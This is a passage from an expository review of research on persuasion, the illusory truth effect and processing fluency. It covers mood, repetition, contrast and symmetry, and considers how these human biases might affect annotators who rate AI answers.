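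Petty and Briñol fit these results into the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that Petty developed with John Cacioppo. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. When people think little, a good mood raises their evaluation. When they think hard, a mood that comes before the message can bias their thoughts, and a mood that comes after it can change how much they rely on those thoughts. A mood that comes before the message can also affect how hard people think, if nothing else determines this.

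The effect of a compliment in an AI answer might therefore depend on where it appears. In the first line, it could make an annotator read less critically or think more favourably of the advice, while in the last line it could make the annotator more certain of a verdict already reached, even a negative one. This is an extrapolation, because the moods in these experiments were unrelated to the message, whereas an annotator may count a compliment as a merit or fault of the answer.

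### Anger, disgust, surprise and awe

Happiness is pleasant and tends to make people feel certain, while sadness is unpleasant and tends to make them doubtful. The 2007 experiments therefore could not show whether happy students relied on their thoughts because the thoughts seemed true or because the students felt good about them. Briñol, Petty and colleagues (2018), in *Affective and cognitive validation of thoughts*, separated these explanations by using anger and disgust, which are unpleasant but go with confidence, and surprise and awe, which are usually pleasant but go with doubt.

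Anger and disgust are less pleasant than surprise and awe, but they come with more confidence. Across five experiments, angry or disgusted people relied on their thoughts more than surprised or awed people did when the experimenters had made confidence prominent, and less when they had made pleasantness prominent.

Petty and Briñol describe an experiment of this kind. Participants thought about either their best or their worst qualities as job candidates, then wrote about a time when they had felt angry or surprised. Next, they filled in missing letters in words. Some participants got words about thinking, meant to draw their attention to the confidence or doubt in the emotion, while others got words about feelings, meant to draw their attention to how pleasant the emotion was. All of them then rated themselves as job candidates.

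Whether participants had listed good or bad qualities affected the angry ones more than the surprised ones after the words about thinking, and less after the words about feelings. Anger could therefore strengthen or weaken the effect of the same thought.

A related experiment compared disgust with sadness in a setting meant to encourage students to attend to their confidence in their thoughts. Students who had listed their good qualities rated themselves more favourably when disgusted than when sad, while those who had listed their bad qualities rated themselves less favourably. In a follow-up about a friend's moral or immoral behaviour, disgust made favourable judgements more favourable and harsh ones harsher. The effect on favourable judgements is hard to explain if disgust only signals that something is wrong.

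These results support a distinction between cognitive and affective validation, but they make the theory harder to use outside the laboratory. An experimenter can use a word puzzle to direct attention to the certainty or the unpleasantness of anger, but researchers usually don't know which of these an irritated reader is attending to. In earlier experiments by Briñol and Petty, which used no puzzle, people's thoughts influenced their judgements when they were angry but not when they were surprised. This is some evidence that confidence matters more than pleasantness when nothing directs people's attention. Unless researchers can predict which aspect people will attend to, the theory can explain almost any effect of anger after the fact.

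### How strong the evidence is

The theory applies mainly to people who think carefully, because it requires them to have thoughts about a message and care whether those thoughts are right. In another of the 2007 experiments, participants read about a new foster care programme and then acted out a happy or sad script. The researchers also measured need for cognition, the tendency to think carefully. Participants who scored high showed the same interaction as in the identification card experiment. Among those who scored low, happiness made attitudes more favourable whether the arguments were strong or weak.

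If this holds for AI evaluation, a good mood should raise the scores of annotators who hurry through hundreds of short answers, but push the scores of those who study each answer toward the extremes. A developer who doesn't know how carefully each person worked could not correct for mood by subtracting a fixed amount.

This kind of difference between groups is hard to establish. If half of a sample shows an effect and the other half doesn't, detecting that difference takes about four times as many people as detecting the effect in a sample where everyone shows it, because the comparison uses two estimates that are each based on half of the data. The evidence that self-validation depends on careful thinking is therefore probably weaker than the evidence for the basic interaction, unless the samples were much larger.

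Many of the participants were college students, and much of the work on emotion dates from before psychologists commonly registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. The results are consistent across topics and procedures, which is encouraging, but most of these experiments come from Petty, Briñol and their collaborators. Briñol, Petty and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Validation Theory*, have since extended the theory to exams, sport and other kinds of performance. Santos, Horcajo and colleagues (2024), in *Changing attitudes about a pro-environmental proposal concerning solar power*, tested whether learning that a message came from someone in one's own group or another group could validate thoughts. Neither Petty nor Briñol co-wrote that study, but Javier Horcajo works at Briñol's university and had already collaborated with both of them.

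No outside group appears to have published a direct replication of the 2007 experiments. The closest independent test is Huntsinger's *Incidental Experiences of Affective Coherence and Incoherence Influence Persuasion* (2013). Participants listened to happy or sad music, then did a word task in which words such as "smile" or "glum" flashed too briefly for them to notice. When they did this after reading a message, a match between music and words gave them more confidence in their thoughts and made the strength of the arguments matter more to their attitudes. When they did it before reading the message, a match made the strength of the arguments matter less.

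Huntsinger's results support the claims about confidence and timing, but they do not show that happiness makes people more confident in their thoughts. Sad music with sad words also counted as a match, so the extra confidence came from the music matching the words rather than from feeling good.

Petty and Briñol review a 2012 experiment on styles of thinking by Minkyung Koo, Gerald Clore and others. South Korean and European American students chose which of many possible causes were relevant to a murder. Earlier research suggested that East Asians tend to consider more causes. Happy Koreans did choose more causes than happy Americans, but the difference disappeared among sad students. A good mood may encourage people to keep thinking in their usual way, which is a broader claim than the one Briñol and colleagues tested in 2007.

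A related finding about confidence has not replicated. In *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, Karmarkar and Tormala proposed that experts are more persuasive when they express uncertainty, and non-experts when they express certainty. In a 2024 replication, Løhre and colleagues found that expressing certainty made experts slightly more persuasive (*d* = 0.28) and had no reliable effect for non-experts (*d* = 0.10). This research concerns the confidence of the person giving the message, so the failed replication does not count directly against self-validation theory.

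## Repeated statements and judgements of truth

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen or heard before, whether or not it is true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and it is among the best-documented processing biases. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect this explains.

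### The 1977 experiment and the standard design

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked students to judge whether 60 statements were true or false and to rate how sure they were. The statements covered topics from politics to sport and the arts. All of them sounded plausible, but few students would have known which were true. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on repetition and opinions, gives the false statement "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies" as an example.

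The students rated how confident they were that statements were true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements came up in every session and others did not. The students became more confident in the repeated statements, both true and false. Their ratings of the other statements did not change, so they had not simply become more trusting over the month.

Most later experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read or hear a list of statements, often while doing a task such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, they judge the truth of a longer list of statements, about half of them repeated and the rest new. The effect is the difference between the average truth ratings of the repeated and new statements. Some researchers instead compare ratings of the same statement before and after repetition, which tends to give a smaller effect.

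Researchers choose which statements to repeat without regard to their truth, so having seen a statement before is not evidence that it is true or false. In the rating formula given earlier, repetition changes *f*, the ease of processing, but not *q*, the quality being rated.

Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) catalogued 181 studies in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. Most of the studies used trivia repeated word for word in a single session, and all came from Western universities. The effect is therefore best established for isolated facts that Western participants see twice within about an hour.

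### Making statements easier to read without repeating them

Repetition makes a statement easier to process, but it also leaves a memory of the statement. *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) separated the two by varying how easy statements were to read, without repeating them. The 229 students read 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out against the white background, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read.

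The students judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process is likely to make it seem truer, but the effect was small (about *d* = 0.13).

The effect of visual clarity on judgements of truth may be unreliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to replicate a 2008 experiment in which statements seemed truer when they were unexpectedly easy to read after a run of difficult ones. In two online experiments, one of them preregistered, neither high contrast nor an unexpected change in contrast affected judgements of truth. Participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast had made them easier to read. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results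 with the published studies, the overall effect of contrast looked less robust than previously thought. A cleaner font might therefore make an AI answer easier to read, and perhaps more pleasant, without making its claims seem truer.

### How large the effect of repetition is

There is much stronger evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies in this field report larger effects than big ones, probably in part because small studies with weak results often go unpublished. To correct for this, Ye and colleagues modelled how the reported effect grows with a study's sampling error, and estimated that a study with no sampling error would find an effect of *g* = 0.37 (95% confidence interval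 0.30 to 0.44).

Many of the statistics behind the estimate were themselves estimated. Henderson and colleagues abandoned a planned meta-analysis because many papers left out the numbers needed to calculate an effect size. Ye and colleagues estimated the missing standard deviations for 136 of the 366 effects and the missing correlations for 282. Using higher or lower values kept the result between 0.35 and 0.44. The correction is also less accurate when studies differ as much as these do.

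A second estimate is almost twice as large. *An overview of TED* describes an open database of individual answers from truth-effect experiments and reports an average effect of 0.70 in an illustrative meta-analysis of 49 studies. Most of the gap probably comes from the correction that Ye and colleagues applied, which the TED analysis lacks. Their supplement gives an uncorrected figure of 0.57. TED also includes only studies with openly available data, which *An overview of TED* describes as a biased sample. The experiments in the two collections may differ in design as well, since Ye and colleagues included many with features that weaken the effect.

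An effect of 0.37 corresponds to a chance of about 60% that a repeated statement gets a higher truth rating than a new one. The calculation is

chance = Φ(*g* / √2) = Φ(0.26) ≈ 0.60,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. It assumes that ratings of repeated and new statements both follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the two ratings come from different people chosen at random.

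The 60% strictly applies to participants' average ratings over many statements, because *g* here compares those averages. Ratings of single statements vary more, so the chance that one repeated statement is rated truer than one new statement is closer to 50%. When both averages come from the same person, the chance is higher than 60%, because a trusting person rates both kinds of statement highly, and comparing within one person removes differences in how trusting people are. If the two averages correlate at 0.5, the chance is about 64%.

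The TED experiments that asked for a "true" or "false" answer show the effect more directly. According to the database's statistical model, a typical participant accepts about 50% of new statements and 65% of repeated ones. The effect varies greatly between people but much less between statements. If the individual effects follow a bell curve, the model implies that about one person in five is no more likely, or even less likely, to accept a repeated statement than a new one. A group of annotators could therefore show the bias on average even though some of its members do not have it.

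The content of a statement still matters more than repetition. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by *d* = 1.12, about three times the overall effect of repetition. For news headlines, Ye and colleagues put the effect of repetition at only 0.17.

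### Why repetition makes statements seem true

According to the fluency explanation, the illusory truth effect is a misattribution. A participant who reads "Osorno is in Chile" for the second time finds it easier to take in, and treats that ease as a sign that the statement is true, although it comes from having read the statement before. The strongest support comes from experiments in which participants learn that easy statements tend to be false, and then judge easy statements to be less true. Ease can therefore raise or lower belief in a statement, depending on what people take it to mean.

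But repetition seems to involve more than ease of reading. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, using either colour contrast or repetition. The association was harder to teach with repetition, and participants who learned it with colour contrast did not apply it to repeated statements. If colour contrast and repetition worked through the same feeling of ease, the association should have carried over.

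Another possible explanation is that people believe a statement because it feels familiar, perhaps from a source they can no longer identify. Ozubko and Fugelsang review evidence that familiarity matters more than repetition itself. In a 1985 study, people were more likely to accept statements about familiar topics, and in a 1989 study, repetition had no effect in fields that participants said they knew nothing about. The 1989 result is hard to reconcile with later experiments in which repetition increased belief even in meaningless sentences such as "A ma is bigger than an omp".

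The referential theory explains the effect through associations in memory. The statement "Osorno is in Chile" refers to a city, a country and the location of one within the other. The first reading activates a person's associations with these and strengthens the links between them. On a second reading the parts fit together better, and the person takes this coherence as a sign of truth. Nonsense words have no associations at first, but the first reading may create some.

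The referential theory and a simple familiarity account make different predictions when words recur with a different meaning. Someone who has read "Osorno is in Peru" will find "Osorno" and "is in" familiar in "Osorno is in Chile", but the new links conflict with the old ones, so the referential theory predicts no increase in belief.

The explanations are compatible, since a coherent set of associations would also make a statement easier to process. Existing studies don't separate them well. Ye and colleagues found that paraphrases produced at least as large an effect as exact repetition, though only 16 effect sizes involved paraphrases. This suggests that a statement's meaning matters more than how its words look. That fits both the referential theory and conceptual fluency, or ease of understanding.

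### Whether people consult knowledge or fluency first

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition increased people's belief in statements whether or not they knew the correct answer. They tested statements that contradict common knowledge, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Psychologists had long assumed that repetition affects only people who don't know the answer.

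Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how this happens. In one, people search their memory first and fall back on fluency only if they find nothing relevant. In the other, people who experience a statement as fluent answer "true" straight away, and search their memory only when it does not feel fluent. Let *K* be the chance of finding the relevant knowledge, *F* the chance of relying on fluency and *G* the chance of guessing "true". The chance of accepting a false statement is then

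knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]

fluency first: *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*.

Suppose a person has a 90% chance of remembering that the Pacific is larger, answers "true" half the time when guessing, and relies on fluency 10% of the time for a new statement and 30% for a repeated one. If the person consults knowledge before fluency, repetition raises the chance of accepting the false statement about the Atlantic from 5.5% to 6.5%. If the person relies on fluency first, repetition raises it from 14.5% to 33.5%. The models therefore differ most for falsehoods that people can easily recognise.

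The 2015 data fitted the fluency-first model better, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, a reply that appeared online in December 2025, disputes the comparison. In the original knowledge-first model, people could give the same answers whether they relied on fluency or guessed, so the data could not determine how often they did each. The model also assumed that people can use knowledge to reject a false statement as easily as to accept a true one. A true statement resembles what a person remembers, which helps them recall it, whereas rejecting a false one also requires them to notice a conflict.

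With both problems corrected, the two models fitted the earlier experiments about equally well. The researchers then ran two new experiments with 324 participants, under conditions designed to distinguish between the models. One included falsehoods so implausible that nearly everyone should reject them. The results strongly favoured the knowledge-first model.

The reply does not show that knowledgeable people are immune to repetition, because someone can know a fact and still fail to recall it while reading. In the knowledge-first model, people can rely on fluency when this happens. With *K* at 50% in the example above, repetition would raise acceptance by 5 percentage points. In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Heck and Schmidt ask whether, under the same two models, repetition makes people worse at telling true from false or only more willing to say "true". If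 knowledge comes first, repetition mainly makes people more willing to say "true" when they have no relevant knowledge to draw on.

Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, used the speed of people's answers to study how repetition affects judgements of truth. Their diffusion model assumes that a person gathers evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, one for "true" and one for "false". Repetition could make evidence for "true" build up faster, start the person closer to the "true" threshold (a response bias), or shorten the time spent outside the decision, such as on reading the statement.

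In the first experiment, 75 people judged statements ten minutes and a week after the exposure phase. Repetition had all three effects, though they were weaker after a week. In the second, 81 people read questions, some repeated, and then judged one-word answers. They read repeated questions faster and were biased towards "true", but evidence built up no faster once the answer appeared. When Stump and colleagues included question-reading time in the analysis, evidence did seem to build up faster, perhaps because people had begun to decide while reading. The samples were small, but the results suggest that no single process accounts for the whole effect.

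### When ease is a reasonable guide to truth

Ease of processing can be a sensible cue to truth. The psychologist Christian Unkelbach has argued that people learn from experience to treat ease as a sign of truth if the true statements they meet are usually easier to process than the false ones.

Imagine that a person hears 100 true and 100 false statements. Sixty of the true ones feel easy, because people repeat them often, but only 30 of the false ones do. By Bayes' rule,

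P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

= (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

Before considering ease, the person could only give each statement a 50% chance of being true. Now an easy statement has a 67% chance, and a difficult one has a 36% chance, because 40 of the 110 difficult statements are true. Someone who uses ease as a cue will make fewer mistakes than someone who ignores it.

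If advertisers and campaigners repeat falsehoods as often as other people repeat truths, 60 of the false statements will feel easy too. An easy statement will then be true 50% of the time, and ease will no longer help people tell true statements from false ones. If 80 of the false statements feel easy, the figure falls to 43%, and ease becomes a sign of falsehood. In both cases, a person who still follows the old rule will give easy statements a 67% chance of being true.

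*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to defend the cue on different grounds. If a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors, people will have more accurate beliefs if they give more credence to statements the source repeats. For example, a colleague who says once that a meeting starts at three may have misspoken, but is less likely to have done so if they say it again later. This argument depends on the errors being occasional slips, because a colleague who has misread the calendar will repeat the same wrong time in every reminder.

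Whether fluency remains a useful cue also depends on how readily people stop trusting it when conditions change. They can do so when the signal is very clear, such as when experimenters tell them that every statement in the exposure phase was false. A less obvious change may have no effect. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, had 527 people read 60 statements about products with invented brand names such as Yabu and Pulki. For half of the participants, labels identified 20% of the statements as advertising and 60% as the results of scientific studies. For the other half, the shares were reversed.

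Participants then rated these statements and 60 new ones. Both groups rated the repeated statements as truer than the new ones, and the amount of advertising made no difference. Since advertising can be accurate, it is hard to say how much less the second group should have trusted what it had read. But the result gives little reason to expect people to adjust on their own when a source becomes less reliable.

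### What weakens the effect

The effect of repetition depends heavily on the task people do when they first encounter a statement. The table gives Ye and colleagues' estimates for different conditions in the exposure phase, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition at first exposure | Effect sizes | *g* | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants only read or listen | 73 | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
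| Participants do a task unrelated to truth | 213 | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| Participants judge truth | 78 | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| No sign of whether a statement is true | 287 | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| A sign that the statement is true | 33 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
| A sign that the statement is false | 40 | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

When participants judge the truth of each statement on first reading, repetition has almost no effect on their later truth ratings. Most of these figures compare different studies, which may differ in other ways, but the result for truth judgements held after adjustment for other design features. In a second experiment with their product statements, Bell and colleagues this time had participants judge truth during the exposure phase, and the participants later rated repeated and new statements as equally true.

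Judging truth may prompt people to use what they know and rely less on fluency. They may also remember their first answer and repeat it. The protection seems temporary, fading after about two days according to Ye and colleagues. This would explain why Hasher and colleagues found the effect in 1977 even though their students judged truth in every session, since the sessions were two weeks apart.

An annotator who compares several AI answers to the same question may read the same false claim in each, and it may seem more plausible by the last one. Asking annotators to judge accuracy on first reading, before they rate style or helpfulness, might reduce this effect. However, the experiments used single sentences, so the remedy may not work as well for a long answer with dozens of claims.

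Clear information that a statement is false can reverse the effect, so that people believe repeated statements less than new ones. The form of the information seems to matter. Corrections after the exposure phase produced an effect of −0.90, whereas the estimate for statements simply labelled "false" or "disputed" was still positive, at 0.27. These figures come from only seven and five effect sizes, respectively, so the comparison is tentative. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier research in which repetition did not reliably make headlines phrased as questions seem truer, perhaps because a question does not assert anything.

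General warnings that some statements may be false made no reliable difference to the effect in the meta-analysis, whether given before the exposure phase or before the test. One earlier experiment found that a warning before exposure reduced the effect. Ye and colleagues suggest that a warning may add little when people are already judging truth, and many papers did not report whether participants had received one. Limiting the time for the final judgement made no detectable difference either, and the effect persists even when researchers reward participants for accurate answers.

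## Clear pictures, beauty and truth: why these are called aesthetic judgements

Ease of processing affects how attractive things look as well as how true they seem. In the 1960s, the psychologist Robert Zajonc found that the more often people had seen an unfamiliar figure, such as a Chinese character, the more they liked it. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect. As with repeated statements, a likely explanation is that repetition makes the figure easier to process. If so, anything else that makes a picture easier to see should also make people like it more, even the first time they see it.

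### Making the same picture easier to see

Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments*, tested this prediction in three experiments with a total of 109 participants. In one, participants looked at slightly degraded drawings of everyday objects. An outline of the same object or a different one appeared just before each drawing, too briefly for them to notice. Some participants pressed a key as soon as they recognised the object, and others rated how pretty the drawing was. A matching outline made the first group recognise the object faster and the second group rate the drawing as prettier.

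In another experiment, participants saw circles for one second each, some of which stood out more from the background than others. Participants rated the high-contrast circles as prettier when asked how pretty they were, and as less ugly when asked how ugly they were, so ease of processing did not simply raise ratings on any scale. In the remaining experiment, participants liked pictures more, and disliked them less, when they saw them for slightly longer.

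Reber and Schwarz tested whether people like strong contrast for its own sake or because it makes things easier to see. In *The hot fringes of consciousness* (2001), they showed 48 people circles for 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 seconds. Contrast should make the circles easier to see mainly when people have little time to look, and should make no difference to ease when they have ten seconds. Higher contrast raised ratings of prettiness at the three shorter times but not at ten seconds. This fits the fluency explanation, although the absence of an effect in one condition of such a small experiment is weak evidence by itself.

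Studies of symmetry support the same conclusion. People detect symmetry around a vertical axis, as in the letter A, faster than symmetry around a horizontal axis, as in the letter E, and they detect diagonal symmetry most slowly. In a 1991 study by Stephen Palmer, people rated the same dot patterns as better figures when the axis was vertical than when it was horizontal, and gave them the lowest ratings when it was diagonal. The patterns contained the same amount of information in every orientation, so simplicity alone can't explain the difference in ratings.

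### Measuring smiles too small to see

These ratings do not prove that ease is pleasant. Several psychologists had argued that ease is emotionally neutral and that people interpret it according to the question they are asked. On this account, people take ease as a sign of a positive reaction when they have to report positive reactions, and of a negative reaction when they have to report negative ones.

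Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001), in *Mind at Ease Puts a Smile on the Face*, looked for a bodily sign of pleasure by placing electrodes over the cheek muscle used to smile and the brow muscle used to frown. The electrodes can detect activity too weak to move the face visibly. Easy pictures should increase activity in the cheek muscle without affecting the brow muscle if ease is pleasant, and should affect neither if ease is neutral.

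In their first study, 16 undergraduates looked at 20 drawings of neutral objects. An outline appeared for about 16 milliseconds before each drawing and either matched it or did not. Eight students rated their positive reaction to each drawing from 1 to 4, and the other eight rated their negative reaction on a similar scale. Those rating positive reactions gave an average of 2.46 after matching outlines and 2.19 after mismatched ones. Their cheek muscles were also more active after matching outlines, but only in the first two seconds after the drawing disappeared. For students rating negative reactions, whether the outline matched affected neither the ratings nor the muscle activity.

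The unchanged negative ratings count against the view that ease is neutral, because on that view ease should have raised them. But the lack of any cheek response in the same group is also a problem for Winkielman and Cacioppo, because if ease is pleasant in itself, people should smile slightly whichever reaction they are asked to report. The rating result also came from only eight people and a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. It would have fallen just short of significance in a two-tailed test.

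The second study dealt with some of these problems. In it, 22 undergraduates paid attention to both their positive and negative reactions. Each picture appeared for 300, 500, 700 or 900 milliseconds, and the students waited 15 seconds before rating how much they liked it. Longer displays produced more cheek activity and higher liking, though none reported noticing that the times differed. The cheek response again faded long before the rating, so the students were probably not smiling because they were about to give a favourable rating.

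The two studies had only 38 students between them, too few to settle the matter. But *Fluency shapes evaluations* (Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo, 2025) lists several later experiments in which easy stimuli also increased activity in the cheek muscle. Researchers use the term "hedonic marking of fluency" for the idea that ease of processing feels slightly pleasant.

### The fluency theory of beauty

In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) developed these findings into a theory of beauty. They define beauty as a pleasurable experience that is directed towards an object and does not depend on reasoning about it. Following the philosopher George Santayana, they add that people experience this pleasure as a quality of the object. People feel the pleasure of a cold drink on a hot day in their own bodies, but when they enjoy a painting, they feel that the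 painting is beautiful.

The theory has four premises:

1. Objects differ in how easily people can process them.
2. Easy processing feels good.
3. People draw on this good feeling when they evaluate the object, unless they have a reason to think the feeling is uninformative.
4. Ease has more influence when it comes as a surprise and its source is unknown, and less when people trace it to something irrelevant.

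How easily someone processes an object depends on the person as well as the object. Contrast and symmetry make processing easier for almost everyone, but people also process familiar things more easily. In a 1983 experiment, participants studied strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules. They then preferred new strings that followed the rules to new strings that broke them. Responses to music depend on both the sound and the listener's experience. Four-month-old infants look longer towards the source of consonant music, whose notes have simple frequency ratios, than towards the source of dissonant music. Adults without musical training also prefer consonance, but trained musicians, who have heard more dissonance, do not.

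Reber and colleagues suggest two reasons why ease of processing might feel good. It can indicate that the mind is making progress in recognising something, or that the thing is familiar and therefore unlikely to be dangerous. Both reasons are plausible, but the rest of the theory doesn't depend on either.

The best evidence that people transfer the feeling to the object comes from an experiment by Winkielman and Tedra Fazendeiro. Before each picture, participants read a string of letters and decided whether it was a word. They then rated the picture. They liked a picture most after a matching word ("dog" before a dog), less after a related word ("key" before a lock) and least after an unrelated one ("snow" before a desk). The experimenters then repeated the test with strange background music. They told some participants that the music might affect how easily things came to mind, and others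 that it might affect how they felt about the pictures.

Participants who thought the music affected how easy or difficult it was to recognize the pictures still liked pictures more after related words, but those who thought it affected their feelings did not. The second group apparently discounted the slight pleasure of easy recognition, so ease seems to have raised liking only because it felt good.

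People can also discount ease of processing when its source is obvious. Reber and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which liking for a stimulus rose over the first nine exposures. After 27 exposures, liking had risen further if the repetition was hard to notice but fallen if it was obvious. The participants may have realised that the stimuli felt easy to process only because they were repeated, though boredom may also explain the fall.

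### What "aesthetic judgement" normally means

In cognitive science, an aesthetic judgement is normally a judgement of how beautiful something is or how much a person likes it. Reber and colleagues note that experimenters usually ask about liking, pleasantness or preference rather than beauty, because they assume these simpler judgements involve the same basic processes as judgements of beauty.

Some researchers use the term more broadly. Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman (2024), in *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, include ratings of how intriguing, valuable, innovative or artistic a work is. They define aesthetic judgements as resulting from a mixture of cognitive and affective processes, and admit that the concept is "a puzzle". Reber and colleagues separate beauty from aesthetic value, which they define as a work's merit as art. A sculpture can have aesthetic value without giving anyone pleasure,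 and a painting can be pretty but have no aesthetic value. They leave aesthetic value out of their theory of beauty because judging it often takes much reasoning.

By any of these definitions, deciding that a chatbot's answer is accurate or labelling an email as spam is not an aesthetic judgement. The argument for extending the term to such decisions is that people may make them the same way they decide that a picture is pretty.

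### Extending the term to truth

Schwarz (2006) argues in *On judgments of truth & beauty* that people judge truth and beauty partly by how easily they process information. This would help to explain why Keats wrote "beauty is truth, truth beauty" and why the physicist Richard Feynman believed that people can recognise truth by its beauty and simplicity. Schwarz also notes that many beautiful scientific theories have turned out to be wrong.

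In a later chapter, *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (2018), Schwarz explains how ease of processing affects judgements of truth. People consider whether a claim fits what they already know, is coherent, has evidence behind it, is believed by others and comes from a credible source. They can judge each of these by examining the details or by how easy the claim is to read. When it is easy to read, they are more likely to accept it on all five criteria, even if the ease has an irrelevant source. People also misattribute difficulty. In one experiment, those who read exercise instructions in a difficult font expected the exercise itself to be harder.

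The table compares how four sources of ease affect the two kinds of judgement.

| Source of ease | Beauty or liking | Truth or correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | People usually like repeated things more | People believe repeated statements more |
| Visual contrast | People find high-contrast shapes prettier when they see them briefly | Reber and Schwarz found a small effect in 1999, but Aktepe and Heck found none |
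| Rhyme | Poets use it to give readers pleasure | People find rhyming sayings more convincing |
| Symmetry | People prefer symmetrical patterns | People more often accept sums made of symmetrical dot patterns |

In experiments, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh compared rhyming sayings with versions that meant the same but did not rhyme. People were more likely to believe that birds of a feather "flock together" than that they "flock conjointly". Rhyme makes a sentence easier to understand, which may be why people believed the rhyming versions more.

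Symmetry makes patterns more attractive, and it can also make people more likely to judge a sum correct. In 2008, Rolf Reber, Morten Brun and Karoline Mitterndorfer briefly showed people additions with dot patterns in place of numerals and asked whether each sum was correct. People accepted sums with symmetrical patterns more often than sums with asymmetrical ones. This evidence is especially useful because arithmetic has right answers, and the arrangement of the dots doesn't affect how many there are.

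People may have taken the ease of processing the sums as a sign of correctness because they were asked about correctness, and would have taken it as a sign of beauty if asked about beauty. They need not have found the sums beautiful and concluded from this that they were correct. The extended use of "aesthetic judgement" requires only that both judgements rest on the same ease of processing.

In the extended sense, a judgement about data or content is aesthetic to the extent that it rests on the experience of taking it in. An annotator asked whether a date is correct makes an aesthetic judgement if they accept it because the sentence around it reads smoothly, but not if they look it up. The term describes how someone reached a judgement, which a researcher cannot tell from the rating form alone.

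### Whether all ease is the same

It makes most sense to call both kinds of judgement aesthetic if people have a single, general experience of ease that can affect any judgement. Schwarz and others have argued that different sources of fluency have much the same effects. In a 2007 experiment by Christian Unkelbach, participants learned that statements in high-contrast colours tended to be false. They then judged repeated statements to be less true as well, as if they had learned to associate ease in general with falsehood.

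But in the experiments by Silva and colleagues, the lesson did not carry over from contrast to repetition. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, therefore proposed that people rely mainly on the kind of ease that seems relevant to the question, so ease of understanding should matter more when they judge truth, and ease of seeing more when they judge appearance.

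To test this, they varied both kinds of ease and asked for both kinds of judgement. Their first experiment had 264 online participants and 56 trivia statements. They repeated statements as paraphrases to make the meaning familiar without making the words look familiar. For instance, they paired "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" with "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys". They also varied the contrast between the text and its background. Some participants judged whether the statements were true, and others judged how attractive they looked.

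In this experiment and a second one, repeated content influenced judgements of truth more, and visual contrast influenced judgements of appearance more. People can evidently distinguish kinds of ease when several are present, as in any real document. This weakens the case for calling judgements of truth aesthetic, but ease still affected both kinds of judgement.

For AI outputs, this suggests that a clear explanation could do more than a clear layout to make an answer seem accurate.

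### Why people also like complex and new things

People generally don't prefer a single line to a drawing or a single note to a chord, as they would if ease were all that mattered. Reber and colleagues explain this partly by surprise. People expect a single line to be easy to process, so its ease produces little feeling and has an obvious cause. A complicated theme that turns out to be easy to follow gives more pleasure because its ease is unexpected. This would explain why, in some studies, people like moderately complex patterns more than very simple or very complex ones.

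Complexity can also make something easier to process. A detailed drawing may take longer to see but be easier to understand, and people identify a letter more easily within a word than alone. Training also makes complex works easier to process, so an experienced listener can follow music that a beginner finds chaotic. Experts may therefore like complex works partly because they find them easy to process.

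These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to test unless researchers measure ease separately from liking. Otherwise, researchers can always conclude that whatever people liked must have been easy to process in some way. Reber and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend measuring how easily people process simple and complex stimuli.

Wänke and Hansen (2015) go further than the original theory and argue that ease relative to expectation matters more than absolute ease. Schwarz observes that fluency has more influence when it changes from one item to the next than when one group sees only easy items and another only difficult ones. This suggests that an annotator who reads a clear answer straight after a dense one may be more affected by fluency than one who sees either answer alone. Winkielman and colleagues still think that some ease is pleasant whatever people expect.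 For example, two push-ups feel easy and twenty feel hard, even to someone who knew how many to expect.

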